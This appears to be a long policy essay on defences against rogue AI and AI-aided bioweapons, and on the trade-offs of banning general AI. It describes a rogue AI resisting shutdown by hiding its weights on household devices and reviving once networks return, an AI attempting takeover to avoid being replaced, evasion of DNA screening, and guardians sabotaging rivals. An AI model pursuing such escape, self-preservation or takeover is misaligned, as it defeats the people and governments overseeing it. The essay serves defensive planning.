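The measures range from freezing an account to shutting down a country's electricity, so governments need a plan for matching them to the danger. Participants in RAND's rogue-AI exercise had asked for such a plan. Gruetzemacher proposes one with three classes of response, and treats accidents differently from systems that actively resist.

| Class | If the system resists | If it is an accident |
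|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious disruption to infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic shut-offs, points where a person must approve |
| 1: restrictions on important infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying computing power, international action | Emergency orders from regulators, dividing national networks |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic harm | Shutdowns across several countries |

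Gruetzemacher favours circuit-breakers for accidents. These act automatically and are easy to reset, like the ones stock exchanges use to pause trading during a crash. If several AI systems have fallen into a harmful loop, separating them may be enough to end it. But an adversary will adapt to being cut off, so officials should impose each measure deliberately and keep it in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone.

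Since July, OpenAI has been aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Axios adds that strong AI systems run across many machines, so no single switch can turn them off. An automatic shutdown could have stopped the July agents while they were on OpenAI's own computers, but it can't stop copies that have moved elsewhere.

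A plan designed for accidents could also go wrong if officials can't tell whether they face an accident or an attack. A rogue AI that understood the circuit-breakers could trigger them to cut off the defenders, and officials who mistook the attack for an accident might reset the breakers too early. Gruetzemacher considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for the most drastic shutdowns because a false alarm would be so destructive.

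A rogue AI can survive containment. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides pieces of its weights on thousands of household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When it finds reports that governments are reconnecting their networks, the program reassembles the weights and restarts the system. Vermeer's hunters might be more useful while the system is dormant, because they would have time to search and the system could do little. The surest method is to leave the restrictions in place or replace the affected equipment, but few governments would keep a country offline for a threat that seemed to have vanished.

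Gruetzemacher also hopes that good preparation would deter an AI from attempting a takeover by making it less sure of success. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, are more doubtful. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they point out that defence planning assumes human opponents, and that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that an AI that expected its developer to replace it soon might also attempt a takeover with very poor odds, because waiting would leave it no chance at all. Preparation is valuable mainly because it works against an AI that is not deterred.

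### Which measures suit which adversary

Neither Vermeer nor Gruetzemacher sorts individual measures by the three grades of ability, so the ratings below are rough judgements based on the evidence and arguments above.

| Measure | Needs AI? | 2026-grade | Expert-beating | Superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and frozen accounts | No, though narrow AI helps | Serious obstacle | Delay | Little effect |
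| Limits on outgoing data | No | Strong for secret weights | Useful if already in place | May delay the first copy |
| Shutting down a known site | No | Often enough | Enough only before it spreads | Unreliable |
| Chip licences | No | Strong on the chips they cover | Fairly strong, unless people help it | Depends on a design without flaws |
| Digital vermin | Yes, but narrow | Possible, rarely worth the damage | Uncertain | Probably fails |
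| Hunter/killer AI | Yes, probably an agent | Plausible | Hard to keep under control | Probably needs general AI |
| Internet shutdown | No | Out of proportion | Slows its spread | It may find other routes |
| Nuclear pulse | No | Out of proportion | Out of proportion | May fail and start a war |

Most of the measures that look useful against the first two grades are laws, switches and equipment that need no AI, so a state that gave up general AI would keep them. A ban would hinder defenders more in finding the last copies, because general models would help them read unfamiliar systems and follow an opponent that changes its methods.

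Timing matters as much as the tools. Gruetzemacher describes a short window after a capable system escapes, when it still depends on a few identifiable computers. Shutting those down might stop even a system that outperforms human experts. Once it has copies in many countries, defenders have to choose between slow removal and measures that harm everybody. Officials who need a court order will probably miss the window, so they would need the authority in advance.

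A rogue AI acting on a defector's orders may never pass through such a window, because a government guards its chips and supplies its power. Compliant states could still limit the AI's reach by disconnecting that country from the internet. They could tell their own network companies to stop exchanging traffic with it and disable its international cables, which is far easier than shutting down the whole internet. The defector could respond by renting or hacking computers elsewhere before the connection was cut, or by using satellite links and agents with portable drives. Compliant states would then have to look for copies of the AI inside their own borders.

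## Defending against engineered disease

Cutting a defector's country off from the internet would not stop a disease that travellers carry across its border. A rogue AI might get somebody to make and release a dangerous virus, either to kill people or to keep governments busy. Because it has no body, it would need human helpers as well as a laboratory and materials. Compliant states may be better placed here than in cyber defence. Narrow AI is already very good at parts of biology, and much of the protection is physical, such as filters that stop small particles regardless of who or what designed the virus they carry.

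A virus also can't plan, so although it mutates, it can't adapt to a government's announcements as an intruder in a network can. The AI behind the attack could still adapt, for instance by disabling hospital computers during the outbreak, so biodefence depends partly on the cyber defences described earlier.

### Specialist and general models in the laboratory

Some specialist models predict the shape a protein will fold into, and others generate designs for new proteins. Genome models learn patterns in DNA much as language models learn patterns in text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a count of 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

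Most of these tools would be legal under any of the proposed bans, but the largest might not be. Evo 2, a genome model released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the rule of thumb used earlier for StarCoder2, its training took 6 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 9.3 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Existing copies could stay in use, but training a successor of that size would require an exception, which Washington or Beijing could veto.

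General models are better at the work surrounding the design. According to the same review, they can gather scientific information, help plan experiments, write code and troubleshoot. A protein model can't help a scientist work out why cell cultures keep dying. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. *BioFirewall* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that AI now equals or exceeds experts on several tests of knowledge relevant to biosecurity. These are written tests, and laboratory work also requires manual skill.

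General agents can also run the specialist tools themselves, just as they can play chess by downloading Stockfish. *BioFirewall* describes agents that use such tools to carry out multi-step research. It also describes biological design software that is beginning to connect directly to automated laboratories. For now, most of those connections are mock-ups or dry runs.

A strict ban on general AI would therefore leave defenders with specialist tools and human scientists, while a rogue AI could combine specialist tools with its own general ability. This disadvantage matters less than it does in software, because a country with thousands of trained virologists already has people who can plan experiments and work out why they failed. Planning is also seldom the slowest part of a response to disease. The ban would also deprive malicious people without such training of an expert adviser, unless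 they could get hold of an old general model.

### Checking orders for DNA

Most scientists who need a piece of DNA order it from a company, which gives defenders a chance to stop an attack before there is anything to release. The company's software compares each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If the closest match is to one of those, a person reviews the order. *Beyond sequence similarity* points out that this method flags harmless sequences that come from a regulated organism and can miss hazardous ones that don't resemble anything in the database. Companies separately check who the customer is.

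Protein-design models could worsen the second weakness, because they can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its predicted shape stays much the same. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues measured this problem in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, and *Science* published the final version in October 2025. They used openly available design models to produce about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the screening software that suppliers use. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

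The software caught nearly all the proteins in their natural form but missed many of the rewritten ones. One tool flagged only about 23% of the variants, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The researchers treated this like an unpatched software flaw. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that they worked in confidence with suppliers and biosecurity organisations for ten months and published only after the suppliers had widely adopted a fix. An expert committee must still approve researchers before they can see the most sensitive data.

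After the fix, the tools flagged an average of 72% of the variants, and 97% of those that computer models rated most likely to work. The second figure is more useful because a protein that doesn't work is no threat.

The missing 3% is also less alarming than it looks. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) made rewritten versions of harmless proteins in the laboratory to see whether they still worked. Versions with a predicted shape close to the original did not always work. The researchers concluded that the design systems of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein to escape the software while keeping its activity, and that finding out which versions work takes a lot of time, money and skill. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues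 (2026) then gave four of the fixed tools a harder test, meant to imitate a more determined adversary. Two did well without changes, and the other two improved after upgrades.

These results all depend on how good the design models are. Wittmann and colleagues warn that existing software will become ineffective if future models can design working proteins with little resemblance to natural ones. Software would then need to predict what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles. A narrow system could do this, but no such software was ready for use in July 2026. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) is more pessimistic about predictive filters and recommends prioritizing rapid laboratory tests, adaptable factories and faster regulation.

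Screening is therefore a good defence against an adversary with 2026 capabilities, but a doubtful one against a superintelligence. It also has almost no record against real attackers. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. That is reassuring, but it means nobody has tested the system against a patient opponent. Screening works only where suppliers do it, so a treaty banning general AI should also require every supplier to screen.

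### Noticing an outbreak

If screening fails, the next defense is to detect the disease while few people have it. If an outbreak started at 100 cases and doubled every four days, the total after *t* days would be 100 × 2^(*t*/4). There would be 3,200 cases on day 20 and about 3.3 million on day 60, so a 40-day delay in detection would mean roughly a thousand times as many cases.

Doctors usually discover a new disease when several patients have something they can't explain. An ordinary laboratory test looks for a known virus, so it will miss a new one. Laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in a sample, whether from a patient's nose or a city's sewage, and search the results for anything odd. Sewage samples also cover people who never see a doctor. But nearly all the genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria, so laboratories have to sequence an enormous amount of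 it to find a few fragments of a rare virus.

Narrow AI can sort billions of genetic fragments, set aside the familiar ones and flag a sequence that is growing from week to week or that looks engineered. If an outbreak doubles every four days, a method that could detect it at a tenth of the size previously needed would bring the warning forward by about 13 days (4 × log₂10). Speeding up the analysis alone would help less. Suppose collection, transport and sequencing take six days and computing takes one. The outbreak grows 3.4-fold in those seven days, and it would still grow 2.8-fold if AI made the computing instant. More sampling sites and sequencing machines would help more, but they take money and staff.

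Software is of little use for detecting disease where nobody takes samples. In 2026 an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a species of ebolavirus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) showed how far detection can fall short in practice. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 10,668 confirmed cases and 5,198 deaths by 3 November. Of the 512 deaths reported since 21 October, 335, or almost two-thirds, had happened outside treatment centres, even though the whole world had known about the emergency and it was six months old.

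Uganda had the same virus and did much better. After laboratories confirmed cases there in May, health authorities moved fast and ended the outbreak, as Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026) describes. They had no approved vaccine for it, but Ebola spreads mainly through contact with sick people's body fluids, so patients' contacts are easier to trace than those of someone with an airborne disease. RAND, which ran the rogue-AI exercise described earlier, also ran one about a virus made with AI's help. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) drew on that exercise in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* to propose better biological surveillance and early warning.

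### Vaccines and drugs

AI speeds up design more than any other part of vaccine development, but design was already fast. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of the virus's genome being published, drawing on years of earlier research on coronaviruses. The first authorisation of a COVID-19 vaccine backed by a full efficacy trial came 326 days after the genome's publication, so a perfect design program would have saved at most two days.

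Researchers spend the remaining time making doses, giving them to volunteers and waiting. People need a week or two to develop an immune response, and side effects can take longer to appear. To find out whether a vaccine prevents disease, researchers must also wait until enough people in the trial have been exposed to the pathogen. No AI, narrow or general, can speed up a volunteer's immune response, although better models might help researchers choose which candidates to test.

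CEPI, an international body that pays for vaccines against epidemic diseases, leads the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of a new threat being recognised. The Bundibugyo outbreak tested that goal. Lurie and Kelland (2026) report in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that CEPI signed its first contracts within two weeks and that the Serum Institute of India needed only 14 days to make enough vaccine substance for the first trials. Even so, no vaccine for the virus had been approved 100 days after an international emergency was declared.

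A vaccine designed for Bundibugyo virus entered an efficacy trial at the end of November, by which time the DRC had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to Epicentre's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). The table compares this with COVID-19. The starting points differ slightly, because the genome of the COVID-19 virus became available some weeks after the first patients fell ill.

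| Milestone | COVID-19, days after publication of the genome | Bundibugyo, days after the first reported case |
|---|---|---|
| First volunteer receives a dose | 65 | 80 |
| Large efficacy trial of a purpose-made vaccine starts | 198 | About 209 |
| First authorisation after such a trial | 326 | Not reached by day 209 |

The two timetables are very similar, even though AI improved greatly in the six years between them. Lurie and Kelland blame the gaps between the stages, since quick design achieves little if factories, trial sites, regulators and funders aren't ready. CEPI still needed $128 million in August to keep its programme on schedule. Scientists had known about the virus since 2007, and *We Knew About the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus for 20 Years* (Jimenez and Nsofor, 2026) attributes the missing vaccine to a failure to invest rather than a lack of technology. A rich country facing an outbreak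 at home would find the money sooner, as several did in 2020.

AI is more valuable before an outbreak. Researchers at the University of Cambridge have tested a vaccine in people that Gavi's *World’s first AI‑designed vaccine explained* (2026) calls the first designed entirely by AI. The university hopes the technology could protect against future outbreaks as well as present ones. If governments had vaccines that covered whole families of viruses, and had already finished the early safety trials, they could respond to an outbreak sooner. Protein models can also propose antibodies and drugs to help people who are already ill, though these need their own trials. Compliant states could do this work during a ban, before any outbreak, largely with tools that the ban allows.

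The doses then have to be delivered. At the peak in 2021, the world gave roughly 40 million COVID-19 vaccinations a day. At that rate, giving one dose to each of 8.2 billion people would take about 205 days. Armed forces have aircraft, warehouses and staff that could help. The Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026) announces a study of how defence and health organisations could work together towards the 100-day goal.

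### Protection against any airborne disease

Masks, clean air and ultraviolet light don't depend on identifying the pathogen, so they can work from the first day. They also leave an intelligent attacker the fewest ways to get around them. A superintelligent adversary could perhaps design a virus that defeats every existing vaccine, but the virus would still have to travel through the air on particles, and a good filter would catch most of them.

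A close-fitting respirator is the cheapest of these measures. American workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted half-face model lets in no more than a tenth of the particles outside it. Some have a rubber facepiece that people can clean and reuse for months, which suits a long emergency. Buying ten million of them at $30 each for the staff of a country's hospitals, power stations, waterworks and food suppliers would cost $300 million, about what the defector in the opening example would have paid for its chips. The difficulty is getting people to wear them properly for weeks.

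Filtering the air requires less cooperation. In a room with well-mixed air, the amount of airborne virus is inversely proportional to the rate at which the room loses it, so raising the supply of clean air from two room volumes an hour to twelve cuts the virus in the air to a sixth. Filters do less for two people talking face to face, because each inhales the other's breath before it reaches a filter.

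Far-ultraviolet light could clean air faster still. Lamps that emit light at about 222 nanometres damage microbes, but the outermost layers of skin and eye absorb most of the light before it reaches living cells. Eadie and colleagues (2022) sprayed bacteria into a room-sized chamber and found that the lamps cut the amount in the air by more than 98% within minutes, equivalent to replacing the room's air 184 times an hour. Cleaning the air in a busy school would be harder. The lamps also produce a little ozone, so rooms still need ventilation. There is less evidence on the effects of decades of daily exposure than on short-term safety.

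Narrow AI adds little here beyond working out where to put filters and lamps. Factories have to make the equipment and electricians have to install it, which would take years for a whole country. Even the strictest AI ban would allow all of this, and a government could start immediately.

Combining imperfect measures can turn a growing outbreak into a shrinking one. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. Clean air that halves transmission lowers this to 1.5, and respirators that cut transmission by 40% lower it to 1.8, so the outbreak keeps growing with either measure alone. If the two act independently, using both lowers it to 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and each round of infections is smaller than the last.

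### Racing a fast outbreak

A vaccine alone could not stop the imagined outbreak in time. If doctors noticed it on day 20 and researchers matched the Bundibugyo timetable, the first volunteer would get a dose on day 100. By then the formula gives 3.4 billion cases. Its case count passes the world's population around day 105, so a real outbreak would already have slowed for lack of people to infect. Meeting the 100-day goal in full would produce an authorised vaccine on day 120.

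The physical measures slow the spread of the disease while the vaccine is being prepared. The table assumes that they start on day 20, when there are 3,200 cases, and lengthen the doubling time from then on.

| Doubling time after day 20 | Cases on day 60 | Cases on day 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days (no change) | 3.3 million | Nearly everyone exposed |
| 8 days | 102,000 | 18.5 million |
| 16 days | 18,000 | 244,000 |
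| 32 days | 7,600 | 28,000 |

Slowing the spread to one doubling every 16 days would make a 100-day vaccine useful to almost the entire population. Early detection matters too. If the measures began on day 40 instead, with the same effect, the outbreak would grow from 102,000 cases that day to about 3.3 million by day 120, more than thirteen times as many as with the earlier start.

A four-day doubling time is also a severe assumption. By November 2026, confirmed cases in the Bundibugyo outbreak were on pace to take nearly five months to double, yet the outbreak still outpaced its vaccine.

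An attacker might release several pathogens at once. This would be only modestly worse in terms of cases, since five outbreaks of 100 cases each have the same total as a single outbreak about nine days further along. The bigger problem is that each disease would need its own test, vaccine and trial, and this work would compete for the same laboratories and factories. If each vaccine programme had an independent 60% chance of success, the chance that all five succeeded would be about 8%.

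If defenders had an independent 50% chance of noticing each of five outbreaks by day 20, they would have a 97% chance of noticing at least one but only a 3% chance of noticing all five. The first discovery would put everyone on alert, and laboratories that kept sequencing samples broadly could then find the others. Respirators and filters work against five airborne diseases as well as against one, without any changes. This is the best reason to buy them in advance, even for a government that expects its vaccine programme to be quick.

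### Whether a disease could finish humanity off

In 2025 Vermeer, who wrote the RAND paper on digital vermin and hunter programs, led another RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. His Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* describes the study. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to the survival of the species. They then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

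The team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but a very difficult one to carry out. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. An attacker's main obstacle would be reaching some communities that cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need to meet four conditions to cause extinction by any of the routes the report covers. It would have to aim for extinction, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it while hiding what it is doing, and be able to keep going after human society has collapsed. In passages quoted by The Sociable, the report adds that extinction would not be plausible unless somebody was deliberately seeking it, and that a capable adversary might combine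 several methods.

Each requirement on this list gives compliant states a chance to intervene. DNA screening and laboratory security make the physical systems harder to reach, and an informant can expose the plot. An AI that depends on a power grid run by people would cut off its own electricity if it killed them too soon. Robots that could run mines, factories and power stations would remove that last obstacle, but a ban on general AI would slow their development, at least in compliant states.

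In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that the team used the wrong threshold. It argues that an AI seeking power would only have to break people's will or ability to resist, not kill everyone, and could then take as long as it liked over anything else. Its example is the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, or roughly one in 8,000, and led the country to surrender. The Observatory also doubts that anyone can list in advance the methods a superintelligence would choose, and suggests that an AI without robots could hire people.

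The objection that extinction is too high a bar is right, and it matters a great deal for biodefence, because a disease far short of extinction could still wreck a country. A commenter fairly replies that RAND deliberately considered only extinction, but a government deciding how to prepare can't do the same. The Rotterdam comparison is weaker, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could accept the surrender. COVID-19 killed about 15 million people in 2020 and 2021 by the WHO's estimate, or one in every 520 people alive, and no government handed over power because of it.

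A disease kills without giving its maker control, so an AI that wanted control would also need a threat, such as releasing something worse unless a government obeyed. How well the threat worked would depend on what the government thought its people could survive. A government with respirators for essential workers, clean air in public buildings and a tested plan for the first weeks could expect to keep the electricity and water running through a second outbreak, and would have less reason to give in.

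## Whether the ban leaves the world more exposed

Air filters, verified software and off switches are worth having with or without a ban on general AI. The ban is harder to judge because it should make a rogue AI less likely to appear, but it leaves compliant states weaker if one does.

Critics argue that careful companies and law-abiding governments would obey a ban immediately, while those that carried on would probably be secretive, ambitious and willing to take risks. If they kept improving their AI after everyone else had stopped, the least careful developers would end up with the strongest system in the world.

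The gap would also grow. If a defector's methods improved threefold a year, it would get 27 times as much out of the same chips after three years. A small hidden laboratory might manage only 1.5-fold a year, but that would still give it 3.4 times as much over the same period. Meanwhile, the compliant states' engineers would retire or move into other work, and fewer people would remember how general AI systems behave.

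Something like this happened with germ weapons. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

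The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons against the West, which had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Deterrence might also work against a government that gives orders to an AI, but probably not against an AI that has escaped. Unlike a stock of anthrax, a general AI might also help someone design the next weapon.

### The lead that a ban gives up

Without a ban, the biggest developers usually discover a dangerous ability before anyone else has it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this by two effects of better chips and algorithms. The access effect is that more people can build the same thing, because a given level of performance steadily gets cheaper. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect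 is that a big spender can build something better for the same money.

If training a model with an ability such as breaking into power stations costs $1 billion today, and that cost falls fourfold each year, a company with $1 billion can have the ability now, one with $250 million next year, and a group with $1 million in five years. By then, the first company can spend its $1 billion on a model that would have cost $1 trillion at the start. The company loses its advantage only if the task, like reading handwritten digits, has a ceiling beyond which a better model makes no practical difference.

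Society can prepare in the time between the first discovery and the arrival of imitators. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to disaster into five stages: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. A ban acts at the first stage, while what the paper calls adaptation acts at the last three, through avoidance, defence and remedy.

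One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), restrict sensitive files to a few people (defence), and plant false documents so that a thief cannot tell which ones are real (remedy). None of these measures requires general AI. But defenders need to know what to prepare for, and testing the leaders' newest models is a good way to find out.

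Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She would use it to stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and help infrastructure companies improve their security. Anthropic and OpenAI used a buffer of this kind in December 2026, when they warned the US government about weak cryptography that their unreleased models had found.

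The buffer is short, at least for hacking, because the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the leading closed ones. According to the UK AI Security Institute's report on the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026), the lag was six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026. The lag has roughly held since then. On three simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose Chinese developer published its weights in November, did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which dates from June. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, gives a similar figure. Across different abilities, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 12 months.

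Six months is long enough for some defensive work and much too short for the rest.

| Defensive work | Time needed | Fits into six months? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, testing and installing a software fix | 67 to 81 days in the earlier example | Yes |
| Replacing the encryption at Anthropic and OpenAI | Up to seven months, on their shortened schedule | Barely |
| Developing and authorising a vaccine | 326 days for COVID-19 | No |
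| Fitting filters and lamps throughout a country | Years | No |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this mismatch as τ_AI < τ_response, meaning that important new abilities arrive faster than society can assess and respond to them. The defences may still be adequate in that case, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour or a developer may delay a release. For example, a hospital that can already work by hand during a power cut does not need a new plan for every new way of causing one.

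In October 2026, a rush of critical software flaws that people named "Black October" gave some idea of what happens when the buffer runs short. Lambert (2026), who describes the episode in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, takes the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, since more people and money were going into repairs. This is a fair reading, but strained responders have little capacity left for an attack by something more capable than today's criminals.

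Wider access also gives defenders better tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists faster responses and less dependence on central suppliers among the benefits of open weights, and Hugging Face got both when it used a Chinese open model to investigate the July break-in. The overall risk falls only if defenders adapt faster than open models improve and reach attackers.

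The July break-in exposes a gap in the lost-lead objection. The agents belonged to OpenAI, one of the leaders, so nobody had a six-month head start on them. A lead helps against imitators, thieves and defectors, who usually have something weaker than the best model. It helps much less against an accident with the best model, which is the kind of accident a ban would prevent. Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument for this sort of reason, and is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against it. Pilz and colleagues add that a model too hard to control would also be hard to use for defence.

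### Multiplying the two chances

The trade-off has a simple form:

Risk = (chance that a rogue AI arises) × (chance that defence fails if one does)

The figures in the table are invented, since nobody has measured either chance.

| | Rogue AI arises | Defence fails | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Ban that works well | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Ban that works badly | 15% | 90% | 13.5% |

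Both bans triple the chance that defence fails. A ban therefore reduces the overall risk only if it cuts the chance of a rogue AI by more than two-thirds, which here means to below 10%. The bad ban halves that chance, which would be impressive for a treaty, but it still raises the overall risk.

A ban can weaken defence only so much, because defence cannot fail more than 100% of the time. If it would fail 30% of the time without a ban, a ban can multiply that rate by at most 3.3. If the chance of a rogue AI without a ban is also 30%, the combined risk is 9%. A ban that brought the chance of a rogue AI below 9% would therefore reduce the risk even if defence always failed. The next table repeats this worst-case calculation for other failure rates, keeping the chance of a rogue AI before the ban at 30%.

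| Chance that defence fails without a ban | A ban that leaves defenders helpless still helps if the chance of a rogue AI falls below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 30% | 9% |
| 60% | 18% |
| 90% | 27% |

Much of the disagreement over bans is about the left-hand column, the chance that well-run general AI would beat a rogue system. Someone who puts that chance at 90% should demand a treaty that is almost impossible to evade. If they put it at 10%, they would lose very little protection by banning general AI, and should accept a treaty that is fairly easy to evade.

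How much the ban exposes the world also depends on how capable the rogue AI is. Defenders with their own general models have a good chance against a system about as capable as those of 2026, so giving up their models would leave the world more exposed. Defenders may have little chance against a superintelligent system, with or without general models.

### What the formula leaves out

Multiplying two averages can give the wrong answer when the same fact affects both. Suppose general AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If it is easy, a rogue AI is unlikely to arise (5%), and the defenders' own AI is dependable, so defence rarely fails (5%). If it is hard, both chances are 55%. The averages are 30% and 30%, as in the table, and they multiply to 9%. But the true risk is the average of the two cases, 0.25% and 30.25%, which is about 15%. Without a ban, rogue AIs tend to arise in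 the same circumstances that make the defenders' AI unreliable. Narrow tools and filters do not have this problem, because they work equally well however hard general AI is to control.

A ban would also change which rogue AIs appear. Inspectors would catch poorly funded and careless projects first, leaving those run by rich states that are good at hiding them. The 90% in the table has to describe defence against the remaining projects, which would be harder to beat than the average one.

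Weak defences can make it more likely that somebody tries to build a general AI. If compliant states have nothing to match it, even a modest general AI could give its owner great power, and more governments may be tempted to build one. Strong ordinary defences reduce the power they would gain.

The formula treats "a rogue AI arises" as an event that happens at most once. Without a ban, thousands of organisations would run general agents, and some of those agents would escape. If there were ten serious escapes, each with an independent 3% chance of beating the defenders, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 26%. But the defenders would learn something from each failed attempt, whereas under a ban they might face the decisive attempt without any practice.

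Some failures are also far worse than others. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes how people make society more vulnerable by putting advanced AI into high-stakes systems and giving it broad permissions, sometimes just to keep up with competitors. A rogue AI might then find other AIs already running the power grid or the army's drones. Under a ban, it would more often have to deal with people and older machines. If failures under a ban did half as much damage on average, the bad ban's 13.5% would be equivalent to 6.75% at full severity, which is below 9%. But a defector whose AI obeyed it might gain permanent control over everyone else, and some people would consider that almost as bad as extinction.

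Finally, the figures don't specify a time period. If the good ban's 4.5% is the risk per decade, the risk over fifty years is 21%. Critics can argue that the risk without a ban is more like a single dangerous period, after which people will have learned to control general AI, but that assumes they learn in time. A ban could give them longer to learn, though it gets harder to enforce as training becomes cheaper, and the MIRI draft would restrict some of the experiments needed for that learning.

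The formula also counts only disasters, so someone who expects general AI to cure many diseases would need a larger reduction in risk to justify a ban.

### A general AI as guardian

People who want to keep general AI for defence often imagine a well-behaved system that finds dangerous ones and stops them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this would be enough. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he assumes that somebody has built a powerful AI that does what its owners want, and asks what happens when a less careful group builds one that does not.

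The out-of-control system has several advantages. It can steal money and computers, lie to anyone, and start blackouts, epidemics or wars to weaken its opponents. A well-behaved guardian will not do these things, and it has to work with many people who disagree about what they want. Breaking things is also easier than protecting them. For instance, an attacker might trick a country's early-warning system into reporting incoming missiles, and even a guardian cleverer than the attacker could not recall the missiles launched in reply.

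Byrnes also worries that the guardian's owners might restrict it. Effective protection might involve breaking into other people's data centres or watching every large computer in the world. A cautious company and its lawyers would probably refuse to allow that. The owners may also have a person approve each important decision because they don't fully trust the system, which would make it slower than an attacker that doesn't need human approval.

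This argument is strongest for attacks that end quickly and cannot be undone. In a longer contest, people would grow more hostile to a rogue AI they had caught lying and stealing, while a guardian could earn their trust and use their resources openly. Byrnes's case also depends heavily on existing weak points, above all nuclear weapons on high alert. Governments could make some of these safer without AI by giving leaders more time to check a warning before they respond.

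In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd considers what a guardian's owners would have to do to make the world permanently safe. AI safety writers call this a pivotal act, a single step that stops anyone else from building a dangerous system. Herd expects early general AI to lack exotic weapons, so the owners would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking them, then monitor everybody. This could fail or escalate into nuclear war, and the people in charge may lose their nerve. A government would be more likely than a company to try, but the risk of escalation would also be greater.

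If nobody acts, more and more people will own such systems, until one owner tells an AI to hide, improve itself and take over. If each owner had an independent 1% chance a year of giving that order, the chance that somebody gave it in a given year would be 9% with nine owners and 63% with a hundred. Herd points out that the nuclear stand-off, which has held so far, has only nine participants.

One commenter sees a contradiction in this. If whoever attacks first wins, then a guardian that acts first should also win, so the pivotal act is not so hard. Herd replies that a successful act can still be difficult, and that the guardian's owners may put it off because it would be bloody. He hopes the first governments to own a powerful general AI will be frightened enough to declare a worldwide moratorium and enforce it with their AI, which would be exempt from the ban.

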